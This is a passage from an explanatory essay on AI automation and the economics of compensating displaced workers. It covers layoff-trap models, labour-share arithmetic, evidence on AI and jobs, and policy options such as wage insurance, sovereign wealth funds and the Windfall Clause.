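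Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60% of it (the labour share). Machines then take over enough tasks to reduce that share to 55%. The last column shows the most it could cost to deliver a dollar to workers if the owners of the machines are to compensate them in full, ignoring the cost of building the machines.

| Rise in output | Workers | Owners | Highest affordable cost per dollar delivered |
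|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −4.7 | +5.2 | $1.11 |
| 2% | −3.9 | +5.9 | $1.51 |
| 5% | −2.25 | +7.25 | $3.22 |
| 10% | +0.5 | +9.5 | No compensation needed |

Workers as a group gain even without compensation if output rises by more than about 9%. If output rises by only 0.5%, a compensation scheme that wastes 15 cents for each dollar it delivers is already too expensive. So-so machines, which raise output only slightly, therefore resemble the removal of a low tariff, which also moves a lot of income for each dollar of net gain.

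Acemoglu and Restrepo also stress that new technology can create tasks for people. Typists and telephone operators have almost disappeared, but offices now employ software developers and database managers. A wave of automation that brings few new tasks does more harm than one that brings many, even if both replace the same number of workers at first. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) that the technology industry was putting too much effort into replacing people and too little into creating new tasks for them.

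### The AI Layoff Trap

So far, the firms that automate have come out ahead. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) argues that firms can automate so much that their owners lose too. Workers are also customers, and a firm that lays people off keeps all the savings on wages while its rivals bear most of the loss of spending.

In one of their examples, seven identical firms can use AI to do a task for 30% of a worker's wage. If the wage is 100, automating a task saves 70. The displaced worker recovers 30 through a new job or benefits, leaving them 70 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, so the industry loses 35 in sales, or 5 for each firm. The firm that automated the task gains 70 and loses 5, while its six rivals lose 30 between them.

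Tasks also differ in how hard they are to hand over to AI. In the illustration, the extra cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone automates 65% of its tasks, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds 70 − 5. If the seven firms decided together, they would stop at 35%, where the extra cost reaches 70 − 35. The results for each task that people originally did are:

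| Share of tasks automated | Change in owners' profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 35% (best for owners) | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 65% (firms acting alone) | +1.6 | 54.5 |

Owners and workers would both have more money if every firm automated 35% of its tasks instead of 65%. But each firm does best at 65% whatever the others do, so a promise to automate less would not last. With more firms, each one bears a smaller share of the lost spending, and the excess automation grows. A monopolist would bear all of the lost spending, so it would stop at 35%.

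In this illustration, owners still earn slightly more than they would without any automation. But if AI cost 40 instead of 30, firms acting alone would automate 55% of their tasks, and owners would be 1.4 worse off than without automation. The loss would be much larger if AI cost 80 and all tasks were equally easy to hand over. Automating a task would save a firm 20 and cost it 5 in sales, so every firm would automate everything. Each would then save 20 per task but lose 35 in sales, leaving it 15 worse off. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

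Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose as a result. In the illustration, the tax would be 30, as much as the AI costs, and firms would stop automating at 35%. The robot taxes of a few per cent discussed earlier are much smaller, but they are meant to reduce inequality rather than protect spending.

The other policies they consider work less well in the model. A universal basic income or a tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm gains from automating one more task. Retraining narrows the gap between 65% and 35% by raising displaced workers' new pay, and profit sharing narrows it by returning some profits to the shops. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending, and firms would automate too little.

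#### Who gains from lower prices?

The claim that over-automation harms everyone leaves out part of what buyers gain. In the basic model, firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate. When spending falls, the price falls until buyers take everything, so buyers save the 35 that the industry loses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, in an extension where AI raises output, that their welfare measure adds up money incomes and so understates what people can buy. The same is true of the basic model. Cutting automation to 35% would raise the price, and customers who don't work in the industry would lose.

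When buyers are included, the lost sales are a transfer from owners to customers, and the compensation test again depends on v − c. If the displaced worker's 30 comes entirely from a new job, the worker now produces 30, and the AI costs 30 to run. These amounts cancel out, so the change fails the test once the cost of handing over the task is counted. The illustration still has too much automation, but this is because displaced workers produce so little elsewhere, not because firms lose customers.

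#### Where do the profits go?

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. Economic Forces had criticised this kind of assumption in February 2026, in response to a widely read scenario in which AI layoffs cause a financial crisis. Every dollar of output is income for someone, and owners either spend their income or save it. If their savings pay for data centres, the money goes to builders and chipmakers.

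In an extension of the model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their profits at the same firms. In the seven-firm illustration, if owners spend half their profits this way, firms automate about 61% of their tasks instead of 65%, still far above the 35% that is best for owners. The gap would close completely only if owners spent all their profits at these firms. They also argue that the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, since layoffs in one industry would reduce sales in the others. But owners' spending would also spread across industries.

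Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the whole economy and reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model too, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to capitalists, who save more. If policy doesn't respond, weak spending can cause a slump. But a central bank that keeps everyone employed can turn the slump into a boom. Firms invest more, and workers eventually consume more because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share of it.

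A central bank has limited power to maintain full employment. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages at first. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the central bank has to let prices rise instead. Later, spending may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would keep costs down and support workers' incomes.

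#### A trap with a way out

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) changes a different assumption. It looks at local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI but choose whether to also keep a full team. A team improves the service and lets the firm keep more of each dollar of sales, but the firm must pay its salaries even when business is slow.

Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales and pays $50 in salaries, while an automated firm keeps 70 cents and pays $20. With sales of $200, the full team earns a profit of $130 and the automated firm $120. With sales of $100, the full team earns $40 and the automated firm $50. If salaries spent locally keep sales at $200 when every firm has a full team, and sales drop to $100 when every firm automates, both situations are stable. Every firm earns more in the first, but no firm can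 get back to it by rehiring on its own.

For this case, Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms make payments to firms that keep their teams. The payments would end once all the teams are back, so a permanent tax is unnecessary. They may have to come with a way to convince firms that demand will recover. If too few teams are left, rebuilding costs more than it is worth, and the best policy is to let automation continue.

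Local spending falls in the model partly because fees for AI go to a supplier outside the region. That supplier's owners and employees gain, so a loss for one city isn't necessarily a loss for the country or the world.

All of these models would give the same result if firms moved work abroad instead of automating it. A firm that replaced a worker earning 100 with foreign services costing 30 would save the same 70 and take the same customers away from its rivals. If the argument justifies a tax on automation, it also justifies one on moving work abroad.

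### Who lost from earlier automation?

The American telephone exchange is one of the clearest historical cases. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators, most of them young women, with mechanical switches in over half of the country's telephone network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), compared cities that switched at different times. Most operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who grew up afterwards were as likely to work as those before them, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But ten years later, the operators who had been replaced were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have a lower-paid occupation or no job.

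The best-known American study of industrial robots is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). It compares commuting zones between 1990 and 2007 by the same method as the studies of Chinese imports, but uses the spread of robots in European industries in place of China's exports to other rich countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Factory workers and people without a college degree lost the most.

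The effect of robots on employment varied by country. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment in German regions between 1994 and 2014, because new jobs in business services offset the losses in factories. Existing factory workers usually stayed with their employers, often in a different occupation. Factory employment fell because firms hired fewer young people. Germany's strong works councils and unions may help explain the difference from the United States.

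Robots are only one kind of automation, and other kinds may have larger effects. In a 2022 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the change in pay differences between groups of US workers since 1980 to the automation of routine tasks. The groups that lost ground had specialised in those tasks in industries that automated quickly. As with Chinese imports, the same groups kept losing, so the losses did not even out.

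These comparisons show that some workers lost, but not whether automation passed the compensation test, because they leave out benefits that reached the whole country.

### What has AI done to jobs so far?

Companies increasingly mention AI when they cut jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which laid off nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026 and said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because a company may rather credit new technology than admit it hired too many people. Mishra (2026), in *Top Economist Says AI Has Become 'Convenient Excuse' To Mask Traditional Layoffs*, quotes the economist Justin Wolfers as saying very few of the layoffs at that time probably came from AI.

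Payroll records are better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data on millions of American workers from ADP, a payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and followed employment by age from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 until mid-2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

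That comparison controls for anything that affected all of a firm's young workers equally, such as a general hiring freeze. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, not to help them with tasks. Something other than AI could still have affected exposed occupations in particular. For instance, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as many technology companies were reversing a hiring boom, although the result held when the researchers excluded those companies.

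A second American study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), suggests how the decline happened. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used the career histories of about 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as having adopted AI if it had advertised for staff to build AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

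Danish records show much smaller effects. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Most employers were encouraging chatbot use by then, and users reported saving about 3% of their working time. But neither their earnings nor their hours had changed noticeably by 2024, and the study ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

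The findings conflict less than they appear to, because an average over workers who already have jobs can stay the same while firms hire fewer beginners, as also happened with robots in Germany. All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show the effects of the more capable models released since then.

The trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe would look different from anything in these studies. They expect it to appear as falling profits in competitive industries that are laying off many workers at once. They present it as a danger, not something that has already happened.

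If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, the losers will be unusually hard to identify, because employers keep no record of the graduates they would have hired.

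## What would it take to compensate the losers from AI?

A government that can't list everyone who will lose from AI can still estimate how much money it would need. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, did this for workers as a whole. Their total income is GDP multiplied by the labour share, so they can receive a smaller share of a larger economy without being worse off. The transfer that would keep their income where it would have been without AI, as a share of GDP, is

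transfer = old labour share × (GDP without AI ÷ GDP with AI) − new labour share

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose GDP grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% a year with it. After ten years, GDP is 1.22 times its present level without AI and 2.59 times with it, so GDP without AI is 47% of GDP with it. If workers would have received 60% of GDP without AI, they need 28.2% (0.47 × 60%) of the larger GDP to have the same income. If their share has fallen to 22.9%, compensating them takes a transfer of 5.3% of GDP.

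Tabarrok worked out three cases. In the first, AI isn't productive enough to replace much labour at a profit, which is Acemoglu's view. In the second, AI also creates new tasks for people. The third follows the forecasts of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Growth rates in the table are rounded.

| Growth with AI | New labour share | Share workers need | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
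| 2.1% a year | 56.6% | 59.3% | 2.7% of GDP |
| 4.1% a year | 51.4% | 48.9% | None |
| 10% a year | 22.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% of GDP |

The transfer of 2.7% is the smaller one but the harder to afford. AI has raised GDP by only about 1% in that case, so most of what owners gain is what workers have lost. The owners could compensate workers only if delivering each dollar cost less than about $1.40. In the case with 10% growth they could afford about $11. (Both limits treat all of the owners' extra income as a gain, although part of it only pays for building and replacing machines.)

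The size of the transfer depends on timing as much as on growth. If the labour share fell to 22.9% after five years instead of ten, GDP would be only 46% higher than without AI, and the transfer would be 18.2% of GDP. Keeping workers at today's income, rather than the income they would have had in ten years without AI, would take only 0.2% of GDP in the 10% case. But someone whose pay stands still for a decade because of AI has lost ten years of ordinary pay growth, so Tabarrok's stricter comparison is the right one for the compensation test.

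### Workers who gain and workers who lose

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's in-house institute, models the American economy up to 2030 under three scenarios, without attaching probabilities to them. In the extreme scenario, AI affects roughly half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025. GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%. By Tabarrok's formula, workers need 60% ÷ 1.324, or 45.3% of GDP, to earn as much as they would have without AI. Total labour income therefore hardly changes, and the transfer needed is close to zero.

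The total conceals a large shift between two groups of workers. The model separates cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) from all others, such as construction workers and electricians. Rounded, and with GDP without AI set at 100, the extreme scenario looks like this:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive occupations | 38 | 26 | −12 |
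| Other occupations | 22 | 34 | +12 |
| Owners of capital | 40 | 72 | +32 |
| GDP | 100 | 132 | +32 |

Workers earn 60 in total either way, but an office worker doesn't recover a lost salary because an electrician gets a raise. The unchanged total is only potential compensation. The electricians could pay the office workers, as Kaldor's bread buyers could have paid the landlords, but nothing obliges them to. Restoring the cognitive occupations' earnings to 38 takes a transfer of 12, about 9% of GDP, or roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The winners gain 44 in total, so they could pay up to about $3.70 for each dollar that reaches the losers.

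The same problem arises within the losing group. In this scenario, cognitive occupations have 21.5% fewer jobs and pay 11.5% less. If the government paid every cognitive worker the average loss, about 31% of a salary, those who kept their jobs would be 19% better off than before and those without work would be 69% worse off. One simplification makes the 9% estimate too low, because the model assumes that people who change occupation earn the full wage of their new one at once, when in practice they often take a pay cut. Another makes it too high, because the 9% includes replacing the old salaries of people who have already found other work and need less than that.

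How the loss divides between lower pay and unemployment depends on how quickly wages adjust. If they adjust immediately, wages for cognitive work end up 42% below their path without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If they adjust very slowly, pay holds up but 24% are unemployed. A scheme that compensates only the unemployed would therefore cover most of the loss if wages adjust very slowly, but miss most of it if they adjust immediately.

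The model's results also depend on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. When Korinek and colleagues assumed that capital expands slowly, the extreme scenario raised GDP by 21.3% and cut the labour share to 41.2%. Workers as a whole would then need compensation worth 8.3% of GDP. With capital available in any quantity at the usual return, GDP rose by 43.3%, the labour share was 49.1%, and workers as a whole needed no compensation.

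In a footnote, they consider a scenario with moderately productive AI, severe disruption and scarce capital. GDP rises by 7.2%, and making up the cognitive occupations' loss takes a transfer equal to 84% of that rise. The rise in GDP is already net of that loss, so it is misleading to say, as they do, that compensation would consume most of the gains. If GDP starts at 100, the gainers receive about 13, pay about 6 in compensation and keep about 7. Even so, the scheme is more fragile than in the extreme scenario, because it becomes unaffordable if delivering a dollar costs more than about $2.20.

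Korinek and colleagues write that no government has made transfers as large as 9% of GDP in response to technological change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too pessimistic. He points out that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slave owners roughly 5% of GDP after abolition. Neither is a close precedent for the extreme scenario, in which the transfer would have to be paid every year. The American benefits were a response to a temporary emergency, and Britain made a single settlement with politically influential people.

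Tabarrok also argues that occupations can shrink without anyone changing jobs, because accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. That should reduce the cost of compensation over ten years, though he accepts that it does little by 2030. It also does little for a 40-year-old accountant, who is still decades from retirement.

### Taxes that leave no worker worse off

Jackson and Kanik calculated how much a government would have to tax the workers who gain as AI improves to compensate those who lose, assuming it could tell the two groups apart. In their model, coders lose and the engineers who build AI gain most. Jackson and Kanik leave nurses and others whose pay rises in step with GDP out of the tax calculation because these workers need no compensation.

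A small example shows why the other two groups' pay diverges. An economy has equal numbers of coders and engineers, who each earn 50 before AI arrives. It needs both kinds of work equally (output is proportional to the square root of the product of coding and engineering), and only engineers can build AI. Since AI and coders do the same job, a coder can't earn more than the equivalent AI costs. Engineers can build AI or work elsewhere, so other employers have to match what AI companies would pay them. If the AI that one engineer builds does the work of four coders, an engineer earns four times as much as a coder.

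This ratio doesn't depend on how many coders and engineers there are. If some coders retrain as engineers, employers build more AI and the ratio stays at four to one. Retraining helps the people who complete it, but in this model it doesn't narrow the gap for those who remain coders.

The government might aim only to keep coders at their original 50, or it might try to share the gains equally. The table shows the tax on engineers' pay that each aim requires.

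| Coders whose work one engineer's AI can do | Coder's pay | Engineer's pay | Tax to keep coders at 50 | Tax to share gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 12.5 | 200 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 9% | 49.5% |

As AI does the work of more coders, the tax rate that keeps coders at 50 rises and then falls. A coder can't lose more than 50, while engineers' pay keeps growing, so covering the loss eventually takes a smaller share of that pay. The tax rate that shares gains equally keeps rising because the gap in market pay keeps widening. When AI does the work of 16 coders, the first policy leaves coders with 50 and engineers with 162.5, and the second gives everyone about 106. Both are Pareto improvements over the start, and neither is better than the other by Pareto's standard.

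The first tax peaks partway through the transition, when pay has already dropped but output has not yet grown much. Tabarrok's formula has the same feature, as the five-year calculation showed. Compensation promised for after AI has made the country rich could therefore come too late for many people.

If coders can also help build AI, for instance by testing it, their pay stops falling once they have all moved into that work, and then grows with GDP.

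#### If one company controls AI

A monopolist's profits are at first too small to compensate coders, because its AI is barely cheaper than a coder. The monopolist makes little on each sale and doesn't sell much, but competition from the AI already lowers every coder's pay. Until profits grow enough to cover the compensation, the government has to tax engineers as well.

The government could instead cap the price at the competitive level or tax away the whole profit, and then compensate coders as before. Jackson and Kanik find that this always leaves engineers better off after tax than a monopoly with partial profit taxes, and that the gap widens as AI improves. Engineers do better because competition leaves more output to share.

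All these results assume that taxes don't change how much people work. If a 25% tax made engineers work 10% less, it would raise 22.5 per engineer instead of 25, and each coder would be 2.5 short. The government would then need a higher rate, which might reduce hours again. The competitive version of the model also has no owners of capital, since all income is pay for work. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, owners receive nearly all of the rise in GDP, so a tax on engineers would miss most of the gain.

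### Whom to pay, and for which loss

Actual proposals are less exact, because no government knows each worker's loss. An office worker who earned $100,000 a year, spent eight months out of work and then took a job at $70,000 would lose about $107,000 over two years. Eight months is about the median answer when Korinek and colleagues asked nearly 11,000 American adults how long a worker displaced by AI would need to find a new occupation.

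Unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states (Casselman 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*). At $500 a week, it would pay $13,000. Wage insurance that covered half of the drop in pay would add $20,000 once the worker had a new job. A basic income of $1,000 a month would pay $24,000 over the two years, and would pay the same amount to a neighbour who had lost nothing. Together, the three would replace just over half of the loss.

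The insurance schemes also exclude some of the losers. Unemployment insurance normally requires a record of past work, so it excludes graduates whom nobody has hired, and they may be among the first to lose from AI. Wage insurance excludes them too, along with people who never find another job. A basic income reaches everybody, but it is an expensive way to compensate a particular group. If six in ten workers have cognitive jobs, only 60% of the money from an equal payment to all workers would reach them, so fully compensating them in the extreme scenario would cost 15% of GDP instead of 9%.

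| Scheme | Who receives money | For what loss | Usual source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | People laid off from regular jobs | Pay while out of work | Payroll taxes on employers |
| Wage insurance | People who take a worse-paid job | Part of the drop in pay | General taxes |
| Basic income | Everyone | None in particular | General taxes, or taxes on AI |
| Public ownership fund | Every citizen | A falling labour share | Returns on shares |
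| Windfall Clause | Potentially anyone in the world | None in particular | Very large AI profits |

Because nobody knows how much work AI will take over, some proposals tie compensation to the amount of disruption. Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes two tiers. If job losses are temporary, an "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give workers displaced by AI extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness is widespread and lasting, an income guarantee would take over. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly starts with expanded unemployment insurance, sector-specific help and relief for basic needs, then moves on to basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity if AI makes mass unemployment permanent.

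In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution, Litan also treats displacement as a risk to insure against. He has favoured this approach since at least 2001, when he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance that would have replaced about half of a displaced worker's lost earnings for up to two years, whatever the cause of the job loss.

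Limiting payments to workers who lose out because of AI saves money, but officials must then decide which job losses AI caused. Trade assistance also required officials to identify the cause of job losses, and Leibenluft reports that it failed to reach many of the workers it was supposed to help. Identifying the cause is even harder if AI mainly reduces hiring. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours insuring all displaced workers. This also treats people more evenly, since someone who loses a job because of a merger may need as much help as someone replaced by a chatbot.

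The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, wants changes that would be useful whatever effect AI has. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify failing to help workers today. The organisation also questions, in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, whether the present system could support millions of people at once. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. Unions in several Nordic countries already administer unemployment insurance.

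Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. The record of American retraining partly supports them. But wage insurance for trade-displaced workers is a strong counterexample, because it got people back to work sooner and covered its own cost. Marinescu adds that benefits generally discourage job search only to a limited extent, and that this matters less if there are few jobs to find.

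### Where the money would come from

Most rich countries raise the bulk of their tax revenue from pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that this revenue may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. They think consumption taxes could replace it at first. Owners of capital pay a consumption tax when they spend their profits, and it doesn't penalise them for investing. If AI systems eventually used most of the economy's resources, human spending would become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems or their capital directly.

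ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, is less worried. It calculates that the labour share would have to fall sharply before tax revenue dropped below its current level, because the economy keeps growing. This applies Tabarrok's arithmetic to tax revenue, and the arithmetic is correct, but revenue that only holds steady can't also pay for a new transfer worth 9% of GDP.

Tabarrok suggests helping workers by replacing payroll taxes, which bring the federal government about 6% of GDP, with a broad consumption tax. If workers receive 45% of income and do 45% of the spending, each dollar of tax shifted saves them 55 cents. But payroll taxes shrink along with pay, so the change covers a smaller share of workers' losses when those losses are larger. If the labour share fell from 60% to 22.9%, the same payroll tax rates would raise only about 2.3% of GDP. Replacing them entirely would save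 workers at most 1.8% of GDP, a third of the 5.3% that Tabarrok's formula requires. A payroll tax cut also gives money to electricians who have gained from AI and nothing to people without a job, so Tabarrok would add some direct payments.

Owners of capital are the obvious people to tax in the extreme scenario. Their income rises by 32, so a tax that took three-eighths of the increase would raise the 12 that the cognitive occupations lose. Taxing returns could discourage investment, however, and wages in the model depend on plentiful capital. This risk is smaller when capital is slow to expand, which is also when workers need the most help, because owners are then earning unusually high returns (10.3% instead of 6.5%) on capital that a tax would not quickly drive away. A tax would do more harm when capital expands easily, but workers as a whole would then need no transfer, although cognitive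 workers may still need one.

Some politicians would rather tax the companies that replace people. In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar proposed an AI tax on companies that stand to make billions by laying people off. Such a tax could also slow excessive automation, which is its purpose in *The AI Layoff Trap*. But it would not raise money for compensation from companies that stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off, or from start-ups that use AI from their first day and have no workers to replace.

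#### Public ownership

A government can also give people a share in the companies that gain. One idea Anthropic has published for fast-moving scenarios is a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that would give citizens a stake in AI revenue. Alaska already runs a similar fund with oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

At the 8.3% net return in the extreme scenario, the fund would need assets worth slightly more than a year's GDP to pay out 9% of GDP every year. What it can achieve also depends on when the government buys the shares. Shares bought before investors expect AI to succeed work as insurance, since they rise in value when the labour share falls. If the government waits until share prices reflect that success, it pays the full price and earns only an ordinary return. It could take the shares without paying, but that would be a tax on the current owners.

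CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* proposes an "AI Homestead" policy to help wage earners become owners of assets, and appeals to Abraham Lincoln's picture of a labourer who saves until he can buy his own land and tools. Saving from wages works only for people who still earn them. A public fund would also pay people without wages, but everyone would receive the same dividend regardless of how much they had lost.

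#### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits they make. The thresholds are set as shares of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of any profits above 10%.

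If world output is $100 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in profit, it gives 1% of its profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion and 20% of the next $1 trillion, for a total of $209 billion, or about $26 for each of 8 billion people. The main reason to ask companies to sign early is that each will probably never earn that much, so the promise costs it little at the time. But payments depend only on profits. If several companies compete hard, the gains go to their customers, no company reaches the thresholds, and displaced workers get nothing from the clause, however much they have lost.

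### Losers in countries without AI companies

Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to buyers in one country, and workers there lose 60 because of it. If a foreign company charges 90 for the service, the buyers gain 10 and the country as a whole loses 50. The change passes the compensation test for the world, because the company's owners could compensate the workers and still gain. It fails the test within the country, and the government there has no power to tax the owners' income.

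If competition cuts the price to 20, the buyers gain 80, and their own government can tax them to pay the workers. Cheap AI, including models that anyone can download and run, therefore makes it easier for a country to compensate its own workers. In work cited by Jackson and Kanik, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton treat AI as an imported input and find that the supplier's pricing affects both displaced workers' wages and the importing country's welfare.

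Even free AI would not help a country whose workers serve foreign customers. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank and its customers in the United States gain, while the staff in the Philippines lose. The Philippine government can't tax the bank's savings or the AI company's profits, so compensation would have to come from abroad.

Existing plans for sharing tax between countries would do little to compensate the losers. Governments negotiating through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drafted a treaty that has not come into force. It would let the countries where a very large company has its customers tax a quarter of its profits above 10% of revenue. If an AI company had revenue of $100 billion and profits of $40 billion, those countries would share the right to tax $7.5 billion. A country with 1% of the sales could tax $75 million of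 that, and at a rate of 25% it would collect about $19 million. Because the formula divides taxable profit by where customers are and not where jobs are lost, the Philippines would receive nothing for the bank's call centre.

The Windfall Clause is meant to benefit humanity in general, so its money could reach such workers, but someone would have to decide how to divide it. Governments that collect taxes on AI could also send aid, if their voters agreed to pay for it. American proposals mostly leave the question open. Anthropic says its policy framework focuses on the United States, and says only that the right mix of policies elsewhere will depend partly on where companies develop the models.

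### The labour share and the law in late 2026

Estimates of the American labour share vary, partly because statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed person's income to count as pay for work. ITIF uses 57%, and Korinek and colleagues use 60%.

Neither figure can show how much AI has changed the labour share, which had already fallen by more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ before 2027, so present data are about equally consistent with AI changing little and with AI changing almost everything.

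Congress has so far created no scheme to compensate people who lose work to AI. Casselman reported in May 2026 that it was doing little to prepare, and Casar complained in June that the only major AI proposal it had advanced was a failed attempt to stop states from regulating the industry. The 2025 budget law made some support for people without work harder to get. It cut food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It also created a national work requirement for Medicaid and tightened the existing one for food aid.

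The same law takes a small step towards wider ownership by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. These accounts may eventually give the children a modest share of AI's profits, but they do not compensate parents who lose their jobs.

Private money cannot replace public compensation at this scale. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, launched the fund Raise Us in 2026 to help workers through the transition. Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* puts the fund's resources at $500 million, which would be $500 each for a million displaced workers.
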